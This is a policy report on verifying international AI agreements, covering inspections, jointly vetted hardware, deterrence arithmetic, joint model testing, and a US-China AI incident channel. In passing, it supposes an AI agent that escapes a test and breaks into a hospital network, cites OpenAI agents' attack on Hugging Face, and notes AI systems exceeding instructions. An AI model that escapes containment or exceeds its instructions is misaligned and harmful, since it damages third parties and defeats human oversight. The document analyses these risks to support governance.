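Most technical proposals therefore use equipment meant to examine the secrets and release only an agreed answer. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could still leak sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They are especially cautious about mechanisms that could also enforce rules, for instance by disabling chips, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

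### Three ways to check a rival

States can observe each other without consent, send inspectors, or install equipment that both sides have examined. Arms controllers call observation without consent "national technical means", a term that covers satellites and, in the broad sense used here, other intelligence work.

| | National technical means | On-site inspection | Jointly vetted equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
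| What the verifier learns | Signs of large sites, and whatever spies and intercepted messages reveal | Numbers of chips, and the records and staff that the host state makes available | Agreed measurements or verdicts about the computing work |
| Intrusiveness | Potentially very high, and the other state has no say | High, but the two states can negotiate limits | High during installation, potentially low afterwards |
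| Readiness | In use now | Chip counts could start as soon as the host state agreed | Mostly still in development |
| Weakest point | Small sites, and evidence that is hard to share | Undeclared sites, and software that inspectors can't see | Hidden flaws in the equipment, or work that bypasses it |

A state can collect intelligence on its own, but Baker and colleagues point out that third parties find it hard to check. If the United States learned from a spy that a Chinese data centre had broken an agreement, it might have to expose the spy to convince anyone else.

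States can make it easier to observe each other without admitting inspectors. In their 1972 arms control agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or deliberately conceal weapons from them. An AI agreement could similarly forbid states to disguise large data centres. This would help little with finding a hidden server room, but it would make any attempt to camouflage a large site a violation in itself.

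On-site inspection depends on the host state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal as itself a violation, and they note that nuclear inspectors may presume that an uncooperative state has something to hide. Without such a rule, a state could block an inspection and then claim that no one had proved a violation.

Combining methods can raise the chance of detection considerably. Suppose intelligence has a 30% chance of catching a violation, inspections 40% and whistleblowers 20%. If the chances are independent, the combined chance is

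$$1 - (0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.8) \approx 66\%.$$

Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence to their three technical layers and consider all six largely independent, but this is doubtful for some violations. A small underground site with a few loyal staff would be hard for satellites to see, would not be on the inspectors' list and would have few potential whistleblowers.

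### How soon the tools could be ready

Three research groups have estimated how soon states could verify AI agreements. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the most optimistic assessment of technical methods.

| Estimate | Available soonest | Needs more work | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
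| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Physical inspections, immediately | The vast majority of methods, which need years of research and development | Substantial political will and some participation by the monitored countries |
| Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | Checks of some agreements with existing hardware | Verifying rules on AI in data centres, possible within a few years | Serious efforts to build the equipment |
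| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence, with relatively little preparation | On-chip and off-chip methods, which states could probably evade for now | Significant progress on a list of open problems; no date given |

The estimates measure different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. Scher and Thiergart count how many methods are ready and find that most are not, but they think physical access can often replace missing technology. In their view, two governments that trusted inspectors enough to open their data centres could verify some agreements very soon. Harack and colleagues ask when a whole scheme could work. Their example needs simple verification devices in data centres, plus a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run computations without exposing secrets. Baker and colleagues ask when a method could withstand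 a state determined to defeat it, which is a higher standard than a working prototype.

Researchers disagree over how much inspectors can achieve before the equipment exists. Scher and Thiergart rely more on entering buildings and counting chips, while Baker and colleagues rely more on the people who work there. Neither approach can establish in detail what the chips are computing.

Agreement among the three groups is weaker evidence than it looks because the groups overlap. Miles Brundage contributed to both the Baker and Harack reports, and Aaron Scher to both his own and the Harack report. According to the December 2026 survey mentioned earlier, the technical tools were still not ready. This does not contradict Harack and colleagues, whose "few years" timeline depends on serious efforts.

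Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about verifying AI outside data centres. They expect detailed rules on mobile devices in sensitive areas, such as weapons, to face severe political challenges. A drone can carry its model on board, and few armies would let a rival examine the software.

Chinese and American researchers have also begun to work on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) discusses methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust. Trust matters here because each country might reasonably suspect a device designed entirely in the other. The methods vary in maturity, and the researchers want further testing with public authorities and industry.

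### The quarrel over seven inspections

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments outside a country could detect explosions in the air fairly well, but could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. It had once asked for about 20 visits a year but came down to seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who feared that inspectors would spy, offered two or three. He believed American officials had signalled that this would be enough, but they denied it.

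The difference between three and seven visits is larger than it may seem. Suppose there were 70 suspicious tremors a year, five of which were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would have a 20% chance of including at least one test, and seven would have a 42% chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, and either number might deter a state. The dispute was as much about how much spying each visit would allow as about the statistics.

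The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many inspections to allow. In August 1963, they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each state could watch for violations by its own means. The treaty required no inspections and left underground tests legal, and these continued for decades.

The first lesson for AI is that the number of inspections a state will accept depends on what each one exposes. A hundred checks by equipment that reports only whether the state complied could be less threatening than seven visits by people with cameras. The treaty also shows that states can agree on the part of a problem they can verify. They might, for example, accept a rule on very large data centres even if a rule on every AI deployment is not possible. The risk is that the activity moves to wherever the rule does not apply,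 as nuclear testing moved underground.

Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, the two sides exchanged data about their forces, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year to check it. States could exchange lists of AI chips in the same way.

The comparison fails because models are easy to copy, which makes counting copies far less useful than counting missiles. Inspectors who watch a state cut up a missile know that the missile is gone, but a state that deletes a model in front of them may have another copy stored offline. It could also have sent a terabyte elsewhere in 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection.

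Chips also serve harmless and harmful uses equally well. This is partly true of nuclear technology, since the same type of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But bomb-grade uranium differs physically from reactor fuel, leaves traces that inspectors can collect, and has to be accumulated before there is enough for a bomb. The IAEA's benchmark is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The same chip can be used to answer customers' questions and, hours later, to run a cyberattack on a hospital. Once someone clears its memory, it may carry no trace of either job. Inspectors would need continuous records, because annual visits can't establish how a chip was used in between.

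### Whether partial verification can deter cheating

Sceptics have a strong case. A state can hide a small deployment, copy a model without leaving a gap in any inventory, and move work to a chip that passed inspection the day before. A state that obeys the rules might then fall behind one that cheats, while exposing its best technology to its rival's inspectors. Scher and Thiergart themselves note that a treaty might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if export controls and strong security preserved the American lead. The US government could then control the most advanced AI through domestic law.

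Recent arms control also gives reasons for pessimism. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House research centre, lists Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up among the main obstacles. The treaty's detailed inspection rules could not overcome these political problems.

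Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US security official, thinks competition limits what talks on AI can achieve. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he argues that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can currently support.

The main reply is that verification can deter cheating without catching all of it. Let *G* be what a state gains from an undetected violation, *L* what it loses if caught, and *p* the chance of detection. Cheating is a bad bet if (1 − *p*)*G* is less than *pL*, which means

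$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If the penalty for being caught is three times the gain from cheating, a detection chance above 25% is enough to deter a state. If the state expects a decisive military advantage worth nine times the penalty, the chance has to exceed 90%. Partial verification can therefore deter modest violations, but it offers little protection against a state that believes one secret model will let it win. The calculation also assumes that other states will act on the evidence and can impose a serious penalty.

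A small hidden operation may matter less than a large one, so forcing cheaters to stay small has some value even when it doesn't stop them. This helps more with harms that grow with the number of users or agents than with a weapon design that somebody needs to obtain only once.

Baker and colleagues also argue that political attitudes can change quickly. States created new forms of cooperation after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the 1963 treaty came about ten months later. If an AI disaster had a similar effect, governments could use only the tools that researchers had already built and tested. This is a good reason to develop verification now, even if today's leaders are unlikely to agree to it.

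Scher and Thiergart also discuss designing AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. A verifier would also have to confirm that nobody had trained the refusal away.

### Joint testing by national institutes

Friendly governments already test models together. In late 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. An international network of such institutes has also run joint exercises. The first, led by the United States, Britain and Singapore, tested the general knowledge of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages. A later exercise tested agents, partly to see whether they would leak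 sensitive information.

These exercises help institutes check whether their tests give comparable results. If one institute allows an agent 20 steps and another allows 100, they may reach different conclusions about the same model. Agreed methods would be useful in a treaty, because inspectors from two countries would otherwise argue about the scores.

Joint testing is still a limited form of verification. Developers of closed models choose whether to provide access, and the institutes need separate proof that the model they tested is the one deployed. China was not among the network's founding members, so the exercises don't show that rivals could agree on a result. Chinese institutes could test the same open-weight models and publish their scores, which would be an easy way to find out how far the two countries' methods differ.

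### An incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, led it. At the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House refers to "super intelligence" and China to AI.

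Before the November round, Bessent said it would cover sharing test methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides confirmed 27 November as the date (UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). It is unclear whether the talks went ahead that day or what they produced. Three days before the scheduled date, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

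A government that receives an alert through the channel learns only what the sender chooses to tell it, so it can't use the channel to verify the sender's account. Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network, and Washington tells Beijing that it was an accident. Beijing could use the hospital's logs to confirm when the agent entered and what it damaged, just as Hugging Face's records helped to identify OpenAI's agents. But to confirm that nobody had ordered the attack, Beijing would also need the agent's instructions and the records of the test, which Washington might consider too sensitive to share.

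An early alert would still be valuable because it could help the hospital contain the damage and would commit Washington to an account that later evidence might contradict. A lack of alerts would mean much less, because the sender might have found nothing, hidden something or decided an incident was too minor to report.

As of mid-November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and would then have to agree on when to tell each other. He thinks one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle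 Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm.

These thresholds differ enough that Triolo's would cover the Hugging Face attack if the victim had been Chinese, while Chan's might not. Existing reporting laws would not ensure that Washington receives a warning to pass on, since California's SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report that attack.

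### Rules for military AI

Shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for more specific commitments. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has endorsed the proposals, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* in The Straits Times.

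Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She worries that an AI system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the country under attack might not be able to tell whether the attack was ordered or accidental. Jiang proposes barring AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without that definition, both governments could agree to the same words but allow very different degrees of autonomy.

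Perry World House thinks agreements on AI in nuclear matters may have better prospects than agreements on other uses of AI. Xi and President Biden already agreed in November 2024 on the basic principle that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The prospects for verification are much worse, because the evidence is inside some of both countries' most secret systems.

According to Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

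To make the promise checkable, the two sides would have to define which decisions it covers and what counts as involvement. An officer who approves a list of 50 targets in 20 seconds is involved, but probably has not assessed each target. An inspector could detect this only with records of what the officer saw and how long the decision took, and those records would also reveal how the army chooses its targets.
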